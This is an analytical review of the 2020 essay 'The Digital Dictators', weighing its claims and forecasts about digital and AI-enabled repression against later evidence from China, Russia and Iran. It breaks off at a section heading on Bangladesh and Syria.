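# "The Digital Dictators" (2020) and what became of its forecast about AI and authoritarian rule

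## What the essay claimed and the evidence it rested on

*The Digital Dictators: How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* is an essay about how authoritarian governments use the internet, social media and artificial intelligence to stay in power. It came out online on 6 February 2020 and then in the March/April issue of *Foreign Affairs*, an American journal of international politics. Its authors are the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor (Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank), Erica Frantz (Michigan State University) and Joseph Wright (Pennsylvania State University).

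An autocracy is a government whose leaders do not hold office through free and fair elections. "The Digital Dictators" also uses the terms "dictatorship" and "authoritarian regime". "Regime collapse" means the end of the whole system of rule, not just a change of leader. The essay's data treat Cuba's government as a single regime from 1959 onward, for example, although Fidel Castro handed power to his brother. Digital repression is the use of the internet, social media and AI to monitor, censor or silence a government's critics. Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues (2023) define the term more narrowly in *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, limiting it to measures against digital devices and platforms themselves, which would exclude beating up a blogger.

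### The argument

Kendall-Taylor and colleagues begin with the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. By 1989 it had almost 100,000 regular employees and, by some accounts, at least half a million informants, in a country of about 16 million people. Few dictatorships ever achieved surveillance on that scale. They cite an estimate of one spy for every 66 East Germans, compared with one for every 5,090 people in Saddam Hussein's Iraq and one for every 10,000 in Chad under Hissène Habré. They argue that surveillance now costs less because a government can buy software and teach a small group of officials to run it, whereas the Stasi had to recruit, train and keep the loyalty of thousands of people. Once citizens assume that someone is watching, they change their behavior without the police having to use force.

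"The Digital Dictators" argues that dictators want such tools because protests have become a greater threat to them than coups. From 1946 to 2000, coups ended roughly a third of the 198 authoritarian regimes that collapsed, and protests ended about 16 percent. From 2001 to 2017, coups accounted for only about nine percent of collapses, and protests for more than twice that share. Phones and social media had made it easier to gather a crowd, and in the early 2010s they helped protesters bring down long-serving rulers in Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen. The surviving governments then used the same technology against their critics. They read what critics post and delete it or bury it under their own material. If that fails, they can cut off the internet, as Iran did in November 2019.

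"The Digital Dictators" bases its claim of a shift from coups to protest on a small number of cases. Of the 44 regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017, protests unseated ten and coups about four (nine percent), so about six more coups would have closed the gap. Elections removed 19, nearly twice as many as protests. The essay ranks protest first only because many of those elections followed mass protest campaigns, which is a reasonable judgment, but the counts alone don't support it.

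Another figure looks like a mistake. "The Digital Dictators" states that 60 percent of all dictatorships faced at least one protest of 50 or more people between 2000 and 2017. The appendix to *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020), a working paper that Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright released the following month, puts the share of regimes with a protest at 94 percent. It gives 58 percent as the share of regime-years (one regime in one year) with a protest. If the 60 percent figure is a mistake, it weakens the essay's argument by understating how widespread protest was.

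"The Digital Dictators" takes most of its examples of AI from China. It describes facial recognition at the gates of neighborhoods in Xinjiang, software that sifts text and images for censors, and a social credit system that draws on bank, tax and medical records. It adds that the same tools let Beijing watch its own officials. Censors leave many complaints about local corruption online because the complaints show the leadership how its local officials are performing. Other governments were already buying surveillance technology. The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei had installed it in more than a dozen authoritarian countries, and Israeli, Italian and American firms were selling it too. The essay closes with advice to Washington, including export limits on biometric technology and sanctions on officials who use AI to abuse human rights.

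### Eight claims

Taken apart, the essay contains eight claims that events could bear out or contradict.

| | Claim | Present or forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regimes that rely more on digital repression last longer | Present | Heavy users fall as often as light users |
| 2 | Digital repression lowers protest, now a greater threat to dictators than coups | Present | Protest keeps growing under heavy digital repression, or coups again bring down more regimes than protests |
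| 3 | Digital repression accompanies more violence, but better aimed violence | Present | Violence falls where digital control rises, or stays indiscriminate |
| 4 | AI will improve China's predictive control | Forecast | Chinese systems gather more data without getting better at spotting trouble in advance |
| 5 | Other autocracies will buy or copy these tools | Partly present, mostly forecast | Sales and imitation stall, or buyers leave the equipment idle |
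| 6 | Microtargeting and deepfakes will strengthen regimes' hold on opinion | Forecast | Regimes use the tools and opinion does not move their way |
| 7 | Autocracies will multiply and fragile democracies will slide | Forecast | The number of autocracies stays flat, or democracies slide for reasons unconnected with technology |
| 8 | After a cat-and-mouse phase, open societies will adapt better | Forecast | Autocracies keep the advantage |

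Microtargeting means fitting a political message to the traits of one person or a small group, and a deepfake is an AI-made recording that passes for a real one. "The Digital Dictators" gives no dates or probabilities for any of its forecasts. It predicts that microtargeting will "eventually" work for autocrats and that open societies will come out ahead "in the long term", so that last prediction is nearly impossible to refute within a few years.

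The prediction that autocracies will multiply relies on the claim about durability, since their number will rise if dictatorships last longer and some democracies fail. The authors concede that the number had not risen much by 2020, but they cite data from Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties. Between 2013 and 2018, seven countries dropped from "free" to "partly free" and three moved up. The authors also write that their own research links digital tools to backsliding in fragile democracies, but the working paper has no estimates on that question because its statistical tests cover only dictatorships.

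### What the index measures

The three claims about the present rest on statistics, and the working paper is where the authors set those out. It appeared in a series from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute in Gothenburg, which collects ratings of political systems from thousands of country experts. Frantz and colleagues took six of those ratings, covering how far a government

- censors political posts on social media
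- monitors political content there
- shuts down social media
- shuts down the internet
- filters websites
- steers people to social media platforms that it or its agents control.

They standardized the six and combined them into one scale, the digital repression index. The average dictatorship scores 0.79 and the average democracy −0.51, so the one-unit rise used in all the estimates is large, about three-quarters of the gap between the two.

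None of the index's six questions mentions AI. One is about how comprehensive the surveillance of social media is, but a government could score high on it by using people to do the monitoring. The index doesn't cover street cameras, facial recognition, phone spyware or predictive policing. North Korea has the highest score, and according to the essay it also has the most security personnel and informants per head, one for every 40 people. The statistics may be evidence about censorship and shutdowns, but they cannot show that AI keeps dictators in power. For that claim, the essay relies on examples, mostly from China.

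There is also some doubt about how well the index measures what it is meant to. Its six ratings agree closely with one another, but the index correlates at only 0.17 to 0.25 with three outside datasets on shutdowns and filtering. Frantz and colleagues suggest this is because the outside datasets count many local shutdowns, such as India's in Kashmir, while V-Dem's experts rate the country as a whole. That may well be right, but experts who think of a government as repressive may also rate it high on everything.

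The sample covers 2001 to 2017. For protest and collapse, the authors compare each year's outcome with the previous year's index score, because experts who rate a country for a given year already know how that year ended. In their example, Tunisia's score for 2011 fell sharply because the president, Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, lost power that January. Without the lag, low digital repression would appear to have brought him down.

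They then compare regimes with one another to see whether governments with high scores fare better than those with low ones. But China differs from Mozambique in many ways besides censorship. They also compare each regime with itself over time to see whether, for example, China's prospects improve when its score rises. This second comparison removes every fixed difference between countries, so it is the better guide to cause and effect. It needs scores that change, though, and only 18.5 percent of the variation in the index comes from change within regimes.

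### Protest and violence

The protest result, which comes mainly from the within-regime comparison, is the strongest in the paper. When the index rises by one unit, the chance of protest in the following year is 4 to 6 percentage points lower, from a baseline of 58 percent, and the number of protests is roughly 6 to 10 percent lower. The authors adjust for population, time since the last protest, the state's technical capacity and how much people use online media, among other things. The association stays negative in nearly every check in the appendix, but its size varies: a standard fixed-effects model, another way of comparing each regime with itself, puts the drop in the chance of protest at about 35 percentage points, and the authors think the true figure may lie between 10 and 30. It seems safe to say that protest tends to be rarer after digital repression rises, but how much rarer is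 uncertain.

Both the essay and the paper use Cambodia as their example. After a fraudulent election in July 2013, thousands of people protested against Hun Sen's government. In August an internet provider temporarily blocked Facebook, and in December the authorities in Siem Reap province closed more than 40 internet cafés. In late 2014 the government set up a "Cyber War Team" to look for hostile posts, and in late 2015 it passed a law giving itself wide power over telecommunications firms. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017.

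The dates support this account less well than the totals do. According to the working paper, the movement began to fade by July 2014, before the Cyber War Team or the telecommunications law existed. The two earlier measures came before the year in which protest peaked. The government was also using physical force throughout, and protests over a stolen election tend to die down as time passes. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues write that the movement fizzled out "partly as a result" of the digital measures, but much of the decline may have had other causes.

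Frantz and colleagues considered whether digital control might replace torture and killing, because a regime that can prevent protest has less need to crush it, or might help the police find the people they want to hurt. They compared yearly changes in the index with yearly changes in torture and political killing, and the two rose together in every version of the test. Increases in digital repression also helped predict later increases in violence, while violence did not predict later digital repression. V-Dem's experts supply both measures, which could create a false link, but scales that draw on reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International showed a relationship in the same direction.

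The data measure how much torture and killing there was, not whether the victims were the regime's opponents, so the test cannot show that the violence was better targeted. For that claim, "The Digital Dictators" cites cases from Egypt and Syria. Egyptian officials put spyware on dissidents' phones and arrested at least 33 opposition figures based on what it collected. In Syria, the political scientist Anita Gohdes found that killing was more targeted where the government could monitor the internet and more indiscriminate where it could not. These cases are good reasons to believe the claim, but they come from only two countries.

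### Durability

"The Digital Dictators" mainly argues that digital autocracies have become "far more durable" than their predecessors and than less technologically capable regimes. It bases this partly on a comparison of 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year. Of these, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and the survivors had higher digital repression scores on average.

In the working paper, a dictatorship had about a 3.7 percent risk of collapsing in any one year. Between regimes, a score one unit higher was associated with a risk about 1.3 percentage points lower, a reduction of about a third. But the result was no longer statistically significant in two more conventional models, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. Within regimes, the estimate was close to zero and also not significant, and in one version it changed sign.

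A plausible reason is that capable states are better at both surviving and censoring. Frantz and colleagues measured digital capacity, a government's technical ability to filter or shut down the internet, whether or not it uses that ability. Capacity is more strongly linked to survival than repression is, and its link holds within regimes, while the link for repression disappears. This fits a complaint from Schlumberger and colleagues that research on digital dictatorship too often starts from the technology. They would start from what a ruler needs to keep power and treat digital tools as one means to it. Ben Ali's Tunisia has the third-highest digital repression score on the paper's list, behind North Korea and Turkmenistan, yet it was the first regime to fall in the Arab Spring.

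The claim is unproven, but none of this shows that it is false. The data included only 35 usable collapses, and the authors note that the between-regime estimate would probably become significant if the pattern held in a sample twice as large. In the paper's abstract, they call the durability finding "relatively small and statistically insignificant", and in the appendix they write that the results offer "little support" for the idea. The Foreign Affairs essay, published within weeks of the paper, included none of these caveats.

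Frantz and Kendall-Taylor did not restore the caveats in later work. No journal version of the working paper seems to have followed. In a chapter for *Digital Repression* (2023), edited by Chris Ogden and Olivia Hagen, they write that their research shows digital repression "is making authoritarian regimes more durable". They cite the working paper, where they had said they could not establish whether the relationship was causal. They are more careful about democracies, writing that less is known and that digital repression "may" be helping fragile ones to backslide.

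### From ten years to twenty-five

"The Digital Dictators" reports that the typical dictatorship ruled for around ten years between 1946 and 2000, and for nearly 25 years since 2000. The essay does not explain how these figures were calculated. They do not show that technology added 15 years to the life of a regime, though they are easy to misread that way.

The average age of dictatorships can rise even if none of them lasts longer than it otherwise would have. Suppose there are ten dictatorships, five of them 2 years old and five 30 years old, so the average age is 16. If the five young ones fall, half of the dictatorships are gone, but the average rises to 30. Conversely, when many new regimes appear at once, as they did in the decades of decolonization and frequent coups, the average falls however secure the old regimes are.

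Something like this happened after 2000. The working paper lists the regimes in its sample with their start dates. Of the fifty or so still in power at the end of 2017, only eight had begun in 2000 or later, and half had been in place since 1986 or earlier. China's dates from 1949 and Saudi Arabia's from 1927. Regimes that old had proved durable long before anyone in them used social media. In all, 19 regimes on the list began in 2000 or later. Eleven of them had fallen by 2017, and none of the 19 had lasted 13 years. They had not had time to reach 25, so the 25-year figure cannot be due to dictatorships that began in the digital age. At most, technology could have helped old regimes last longer. The collapse estimates were meant to show whether it did, but they could not.

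### Other cross-national studies

Other researchers have studied the relationship between internet access and protest, with conflicting early results. Nils Weidmann and Espen Rød found less protest in the better-connected cities of autocracies between 2005 and 2012, while Kris Ruijgrok, studying whole countries from 1990 to 2013, found that having more internet users was associated with more protest. Kuznetsova and Tolbert (2023), in *Modelling temporal dynamics*, thought the relationship might depend on the period, and they extended the analysis to 151 countries from 1990 to 2020.

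Kuznetsova and Tolbert found that up to 2010, growing internet use did go with more protest in non-democracies. In a country halfway up V-Dem's democracy scale, a one percent rise in internet use was associated with about 0.3 more protests a year. After 2010 the link disappears. This is consistent with governments having caught up with their opponents, which is how the researchers interpret it, and it supports the essay's account of how autocracies adapted.

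Two of Kuznetsova and Tolbert's other results give the essay less support. Mobile phone subscriptions were still associated with slightly more protest in autocracies after 2010. Internet censorship, when they tested it directly, made little practical difference to the effect of internet access on protest, perhaps because people get around the blocks with virtual private networks. Frantz and colleagues used the same protest dataset and also drew on V-Dem's ratings, but they came away with a quite different impression of what censorship achieves. The two sets of results do not flatly contradict each other, because Frantz and colleagues' index also includes monitoring and their test follows changes within each regime. Kuznetsova and Tolbert suspect that governments gain more from flooding the internet with their own material than from blocking other people's, but they did not test this.

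## China: surveillance, prediction and the export of tools

Kendall-Taylor and colleagues expected better data analysis to strengthen China's "predictive control", the government's ability to spot trouble and stop it before it starts. They cited social credit, the facial recognition gates in Xinjiang, and a store of phone, genetic and religious data on the region's Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. They were right that China collects a great deal of data, but mostly wrong about social credit.

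### Social credit

The essay says the Communist Party uses AI to turn the records it collects into scores that reward loyalty and punish critics. People rated untrustworthy might lose access to deposit-free apartments or to planes and trains. Other observers believed much the same at the time. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, a 2019 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, described officials working on a nationwide system to assess every citizen's conduct.

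No national score of that kind has ever existed. "Social credit" is a loose name for several sets of records, most of which concern whether people and companies obey the law and pay what they owe. In Verfassungsblog's *Untrustworthy* (2019), Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law, described the parts as ordinary financial credit reports, blacklists of people and firms that have broken rules, and campaigns to teach honesty. A company on the food regulator's blacklist, for example, may find it harder to get a license to trade securities. The travel bans that made the system notorious come almost entirely from the courts' blacklist of people who refuse to comply with a judgment.

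Some cities did score their residents. The State Council, China's cabinet, proposed in 2016 to "explore" personal scores. Brussee, an analyst at the Berlin think tank MERICS, writes in *China's social credit score* that the city of Suining deducted points for petitioning the government and for online comments, and that such schemes drew criticism even in China's official media. In 2019 the central government ruled that cities could not use scores to penalize people. Wenzhou switched to a rewards-only scheme that year, and Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary in 2021. Brussee compares the remaining schemes to an airline's loyalty program, and few people use them.

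He may make the pilots sound a little too harmless. Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas studied a pilot that officials had held up as a national model, in a city of a million people that the researchers call Meritown. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a summary from the Stanford research center SCCEI, reports that the city's 2019 regulation had 389 scoring rules, 265 of them penalties. Every adult started with 1,000 points. Seventy-one offenses were serious enough to lower a resident's grade at once, and a quarter of those were political. Two-thirds of the political offenses involved petitioning local government, which is legal. Residents with the lowest grade faced police monitoring.

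The essay was right that social credit could punish people for complaining, at least in Meritown. But only 19 of China's roughly 330 cities had such a system, and Meritown's was closer to the Stasi's methods than to AI. It relied on records from banks and traffic police and on neighborhood staff who reported things like how people disposed of their trash.

The central government has since moved further from scoring citizens. Its latest general rules, the *Opinions of the General Office of the CPC Central Committee* (2025), let local governments rate individuals to help decide who gets rewards, but the ratings may not include private information or anything unrelated to credit. Any penalty that takes away a person's rights must have a basis in law or regulation. But the rules also add a blacklist for serious offenders in the internet sector, which officials could conceivably use against critics.

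The *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026), however, requires government departments to grade companies from A to D at least once a year, and ministries to clear up unauthorized local ratings of companies by the end of 2026. China still has no national social credit law. The government published a draft in November 2022, but NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*, a page that tracks the bill, listed it as not enacted in January 2026, and the 2026 legislative plan of the national legislature's standing committee (NPCSC) doesn't include it.

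Police databases are a much better example than social credit of what Kendall-Taylor and colleagues had in mind. In congressional testimony, CNAS (2023), the think tank where Kendall-Taylor works, listed devices that collect data from nearby phones and police software that tracks people's movements, electricity use and package deliveries. These tools matter more for the essay's forecast, if they help the police.

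### Whether facial recognition reduces unrest

The best evidence that it does comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues. They collected 9,267 reports of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a world news database. They then searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms, and found about 28,000 such purchases by police and other security agencies.

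Police buy more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. This makes it hard to tell whether the technology works. If police buy it where they expect trouble, places with more of it will also have more unrest, and a simple comparison could make the cameras look useless or even harmful.

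Beraja and colleagues addressed this by using the weather, which affects whether people turn out on a given day and which the police cannot control. From 18 weather measures, an algorithm picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The economists could then test whether weather that favors unrest led to less of it in places where the police already had more facial recognition.

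Weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it where the police had more AI. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in the unrest predicted from the weather was associated with a rise of about 0.92 standard deviations in actual unrest. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI, the figure was about 0.69, a quarter lower. Where they had bought large amounts of both AI and high-resolution cameras, it fell by more than half, although cameras alone made no difference.

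AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools had no significant effect, and past unrest didn't change how places responded to the weather. Both findings count against the explanation that places that buy a lot of AI have less unrest simply because their governments are richer or more competent. The study also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. That fits the essay's argument that software can replace some of the manpower that the Stasi needed.

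The result is persuasive, but some unmeasured difference between heavy and light buyers could still explain part of it, because the purchases, unlike the weather, are not random. The main estimate is also only borderline significant, passing the 5 percent test with some sets of controls but not others. Only a quarter of the events were protests and the rest were public demands and threats, though the pattern was similar for all three. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

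The study also doesn't show that anyone predicted unrest, which matters more for the essay's forecast. Facial recognition could reduce unrest simply because people stay home when they think the police will identify them afterward. "Predictive control" requires the police to find the organizers beforehand, which is much harder.

### The cost of false alarms

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that rulers who use prediction face "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A system that estimates how risky someone is needs a threshold above which the police act. A low threshold catches more opponents but also more harmless people, who may turn against the government because of how it treats them. If the government raises the threshold to spare them, it misses more of its opponents.

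Some invented numbers show how bad the trade-off can be. Suppose that a region has 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are organizing protests.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of organizers the system flags | 99% | 50% |
| Share of harmless people it flags | 1% | 0.01% |
| Organizers flagged | 990 | 500 |
| Organizers missed | 10 | 500 |
| Harmless people flagged | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
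| Chance that a flagged person is an organizer | about 1 in 100 | 1 in 3 |

Of every 100 people the loose setting flags, 99 have done nothing, even though the setting sounds extremely accurate. Organizers are so rare that one percent of everyone else is a far larger group. In Gultasli's interview *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, Anastasopoulos gives a more extreme example, in which a system flags 100 real threats and 100,000 people who are not threats, some of whom become threats because of it.

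Better software would reduce both kinds of error and so could make the dilemma less severe. Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that more data will remove it, because real threats are rare, citizens switch to masks and coded language, and local officials have reason to manipulate the figures. Anastasopoulos told Gultasli that officials play down signs of instability in their regions, so the software learns from bad data. The political scientist Eddie Yang ran 10 million Chinese social media posts through a social media company's own model for detecting political content. He found that machine learning does not let a government suppress dissent and still learn what the public wants, as Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) reports.

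I think a police chief would have two replies. — 

A person flagged by the software need not be arrested. Officers can check the software's long list first, which takes more labor than arresting everyone on it but angers fewer people. A government may also be willing to punish innocent people, as China's was in Xinjiang.

A police bulletin leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019 covers one week in June 2017, when Xinjiang's policing software listed 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the camps, and another 706 to criminal detention. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues put the total detained at more than a million. Hardly any of them can have been organizing opposition, but no uprising followed the detentions.

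Xinjiang is a poor model for the rest of China, though. The government was acting against a minority whose anger most Chinese citizens did not share, and it needed a lot of personnel to do so. *The Mandarin in the Machine*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes thousands of small police posts across the region's cities, along with gates that scan faces and identity cards. The calibration dilemma is weakest where a government can pay for that kind of force and isolate the people it targets, and it should be stronger where the controls apply to everyone.

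### The White Paper protests

China's zero-covid policy applied to everyone. For almost three years, local officials enforced lockdowns and used phone apps to decide who could move around. In November 2022, after a fire killed ten people in an apartment building in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, people protested in cities across the country. They held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for censors to ban. On December 7, the government announced that it would ease its restrictions more than it had before.

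Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as a case of "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control until it provokes a backlash and then abruptly loosens it. That describes the politics well enough, but the case is weaker evidence about errors in AI. Officials locked down whole districts by administrative order, not because software had mistaken the residents for dissidents. In their other example, officials in Henan province deliberately mislabeled people's covid status to stop them from protesting over a banking scandal. The economy was also under strain by late 2022, so the protests were probably not the only reason for the change of policy.

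The protests are better evidence on the essay's forecast. People gathered in several cities at once despite living in one of the most heavily monitored societies in the world, but the police found many of them quickly afterward. Protesters told the *New York Times* that December that officers had called them because their phones had been near a demonstration. One man had worn a balaclava and goggles and changed his jacket, and the police still reached him the next day. Officers also stopped people in the street to look for foreign apps on their phones. Phone location seems to have mattered at least as much as facial recognition, though outsiders cannot tell how many people the police traced by each method.

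Tracing people afterward largely avoids the calibration dilemma. Suppose 2,000 phones were near a square and half belonged to protesters. A system with the same error rates as the loose setting would flag 990 protesters and only ten bystanders. People whom the police identify can face severe penalties. CIVICUS Monitor, which tracks civic freedoms, reports that Peng Lifa, who staged a solo protest against covid restrictions, was sentenced to nine years in prison.

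Protests have continued since. Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor counted 3,704 protests and other acts of dissent in 2024 and 5,343 in 2025, a rise of 44 percent. In the last quarter of 2025, workers led more than half of these acts, often over unpaid wages, and property owners led about a fifth. *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) recorded 846 for April to June 2026, well below the 2025 average of about 1,300 a quarter. Wage protests peak before the Lunar New Year, so it may not be fair to compare a spring quarter with the yearly average.

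These figures come mostly from Chinese social media, and the project's research lead, Kevin Slaten, told reporters that the real number is much higher, according to Tibetan Review. Changes from year to year may partly reflect how much researchers find before censors delete it. Still, the counts are less consistent with a government that can predict and prevent unrest than with one that tolerates local disputes about money and concentrates on anything that might spread. On the evidence so far, AI has made China better at identifying people and perhaps at deterring them, but the forecast that it would improve prediction remains unproven.

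### Exports and American policy

The essay's forecast that other autocracies would acquire these tools has held up better, at least for sales. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues cited reports that Uganda's government had used Huawei technology to hack its opponents' accounts, and noted that African officials were attending Chinese training sessions on managing the internet. Wang (2021), in *China's Techno-Authoritarianism Has Gone Global*, found Chinese surveillance technology in use from Ecuador to Kyrgyzstan. Beraja and colleagues identified 176 export deals by the Chinese firms in their study. A firm that won a police contract in an area with recent unrest became about three times as likely to start exporting, so repression at home seems to have helped the industry sell abroad.

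China also exports internet filtering. Files leaked in 2025 from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, showed that it had supplied systems resembling China's Great Firewall to Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Myanmar and Pakistan. The systems can block websites and virtual private networks and monitor individual users.

Much less is known about what the buyers gain. Sales records and company press releases show that a government bought a system, but not whether its police can use it. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a later paper by the four economists who wrote "AI-tocracy", found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. Those imports coincided with a decline in the quality of political institutions, but these governments might have cracked down without them. No evidence comparable to the weather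 test shows that the exports reduce protest.

The United States followed much of the essay's advice. The essay had recommended using the Global Magnitsky Act, and in July 2020 the Treasury sanctioned Chen Quanguo, then the Communist Party's leader in Xinjiang, under that law. The essay had also recommended curbs on investment in companies such as the facial recognition firm SenseTime. The Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime's securities in December 2021, and since January 2025 a broader rule has prohibited American investment in Chinese AI intended for mass surveillance.

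Export limits have been patchier. The Commerce Department restricted sales to SenseTime and the camera maker Hikvision in October 2019, before the essay appeared. In July 2024 it proposed a control on facial recognition systems for scanning crowds, but had not finalized it when the Biden administration left office. In September 2025 the department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, then suspended the extension that November as part of a trade truce with China. Even strict enforcement would have a limited effect on the trade the essay describes, because American rules can deny Chinese firms some parts and customers but cannot stop Huawei from selling a finished system to Uganda.

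## Russia, Iran and the governments that fell

Russia is the most powerful of the countries that Kendall-Taylor and colleagues expected to imitate China. They wrote that Moscow was copying parts of China's firewall, and it has copied much more since then.

### Russia's internet controls

China built its filters while its internet was young, but Russia had to add them to an open network run by thousands of companies, and its early attempts went badly. In 2018 the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, tried to block the messaging app Telegram. It cut off millions of Amazon and Google IP addresses while Telegram kept working, and in June 2020 it gave up. A law in force since November 2019 had already given it a better method, requiring internet providers to install filtering boxes that Roskomnadzor controls remotely. In March 2021 it used them to slow Twitter, and accidentally slowed every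 site with "t.co" in its address, including microsoft.com.

The controls became much tighter after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | Russia blocks Facebook, Instagram and Twitter |
| Summer 2024 | It slows YouTube and blocks the encrypted messenger Signal |
| From May 2025 | Regions shut down mobile internet, officially to hinder Ukrainian drones |
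| August 2025 | Roskomnadzor restricts calls on WhatsApp and Telegram |
| September 2025 | New phones must come with Max, a state-backed messenger, and officials list approved sites that keep working during shutdowns |
| 2026 | WhatsApp is blocked, and Telegram is slowed or blocked |

The list of approved sites goes further than ordinary Chinese practice, because any site not on it is banned by default. *Wielki rosyjski firewall* ("The great Russian firewall", 2025), a report by the Warsaw think tank OSW, calls the campaign the Kremlin's attempt at a final reckoning with the free internet.

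Russians still get around the firewall. In July 2026 CNews, a Russian technology site, reported that interest in messengers little known in Russia, such as Turkey's BiP and South Korea's KakaoTalk, had risen by a quarter in three months. In October WhatsApp's audience on Android phones was growing for the first time since the blocking began, and Telegram's was growing at a similar rate, according to CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок* (2026). The forecast that other autocracies would imitate China is right about Russia, but Moscow has not yet matched China's results.

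Russia also uses facial recognition against individuals. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of him online and arrested him in the metro a week later. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that using facial recognition to find him had violated his rights. Since the invasion of Ukraine, Moscow police have used the metro's cameras to find men avoiding the draft and to stop known activists on days when the police expected protests. Stopping activists before a protest is close to what the essay meant by predictive control, although the police already knew whom they were looking for.

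### Why Russians stopped protesting

Russia has had no sustained mass protest against the war since the spring of 2022. The timing suggests that this is mostly due to causes other than digital repression, so it is weak evidence for the claim that such repression lowers protest.

Thousands of people did protest when the invasion began. OVD-Info, a Russian group that tracks political arrests, counted about 15,000 detentions in the first three weeks. On March 4 the government made it a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, to spread what it considers false information about the army. Many of the people most likely to protest then left the country. The Bell, an independent Russian news outlet, estimated in 2024 that at least 650,000 people who had emigrated since the invasion were still abroad.

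The large protests ended within weeks, while WhatsApp, Telegram and YouTube all still worked. The government blocked those services and shut down mobile internet two to four years later, so these measures can't have ended the protests, though they may make new ones harder to organize. Facial recognition was already in place and probably made the arrests more frightening, but I think the protests ended mainly because of the arrests themselves, the prison terms and emigration.

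The most serious threat to Vladimir Putin's rule was an armed mutiny by the Wagner mercenary company. Its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, turned his troops against the military leadership on June 23, 2023. They took over an army headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, shot down several aircraft and drove to within a few hundred kilometers of Moscow before he called them off the next day. Prigozhin, who had also founded Russia's best-known troll farm, the Internet Research Agency, announced the mutiny on Telegram. He died in a plane crash two months later.

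The essay's ranking of protests above coups described averages, so one mutiny does not refute it. But surveillance of citizens is of little use against a commander whom the government has armed, because he doesn't need to hide his plans if the army hesitates to shoot at him.

### Iran

Iran fits the essay's forecast less well than Russia does, because its government used nearly every digital tool on the list and still faced one of the largest protest movements in its history. In November 2019, it cut off the internet to put down protests over fuel prices. Protests returned in 2022, after a young woman, Mahsa Amini, died in morality police custody, and again at the end of 2025, when the currency collapsed.

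By January 2026 tens of thousands of people were protesting in Iran, according to Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026). On January 8 the government cut off the internet nationwide, and that night and the next, security forces shot into crowds in many cities. The government has acknowledged 3,117 deaths. HRANA, a human rights group based in the United States, had confirmed about 7,000 by February, and the opposition broadcaster Iran International put the number above 36,500. The counts differ so widely partly because the blackout kept witnesses from sending out what they had seen.

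None of these numbers fits the idea that surveillance lets a government keep order without physical force. They are also hard to reconcile with the claim that digital tools make violence more targeted, because security forces who fire into a crowd are not using data to choose their victims.

Gohdes found that killing in Syria was less targeted where the government could not monitor the internet, which helps explain why. A government that shuts down the network to stop people from organizing also loses the posts and messages that would identify the organizers. When Iran's leaders used a shutdown to stop the crowds, they lost much of their ability to monitor them for a time. The digital repression index adds shutdowns and surveillance together, even though they can have opposite effects on how targeted the violence is.

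Selective repression came afterward, when Iran detained thousands of people. Reuters describes officers pursuing them one at a time. A 21-year-old engineering student spent days in jail for filming protests, and investigators later accused him of taking part in the killing of a local official. Security forces dragged a 15-year-old boy out of bed, and he next appeared blindfolded in a confession video. In Istanbul, a 23-year-old student with a modest Instagram following learned that intelligence officers had threatened to arrest her mother because of the student's posts.

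This is targeted repression, and the authorities found some of the targets through social media. But the Stasi would have recognized the other methods (summonses, threats against families, forced confessions on television), and it's unclear whether AI played any part in these cases. Targeted repression can also hit the wrong people, and a forced confession is poor evidence that the police found the right person.

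The United States and Israel began attacking Iran at the end of February, so the war cannot explain the killings in January, but it may well explain some of what followed. Al-Monitor's *Iran's execution drive intensifies as war provides cover for repression* (2026) describes a government using wartime narratives and the world's inattention to change how it deals with dissent. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) found that the authorities were executing protesters and dissidents every week. Iran International's *Iran executed over 2,000 people in past year, rights group says* (2026) reports 2,003 executions, up 29 percent, but that figure covers executions of all kinds, not just those of protesters.

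Many Iranians told Reuters that fear is keeping people off the streets. Air strikes are another reason to stay home, and people may put off protesting while their country is under attack. The quiet since February is therefore poor evidence of whether digital repression works. The period before the war is a fairer test. Years of filtering, monitoring and shutdowns failed to prevent a mass uprising, which the regime survived mainly by killing people.

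### Bangladesh and Syria

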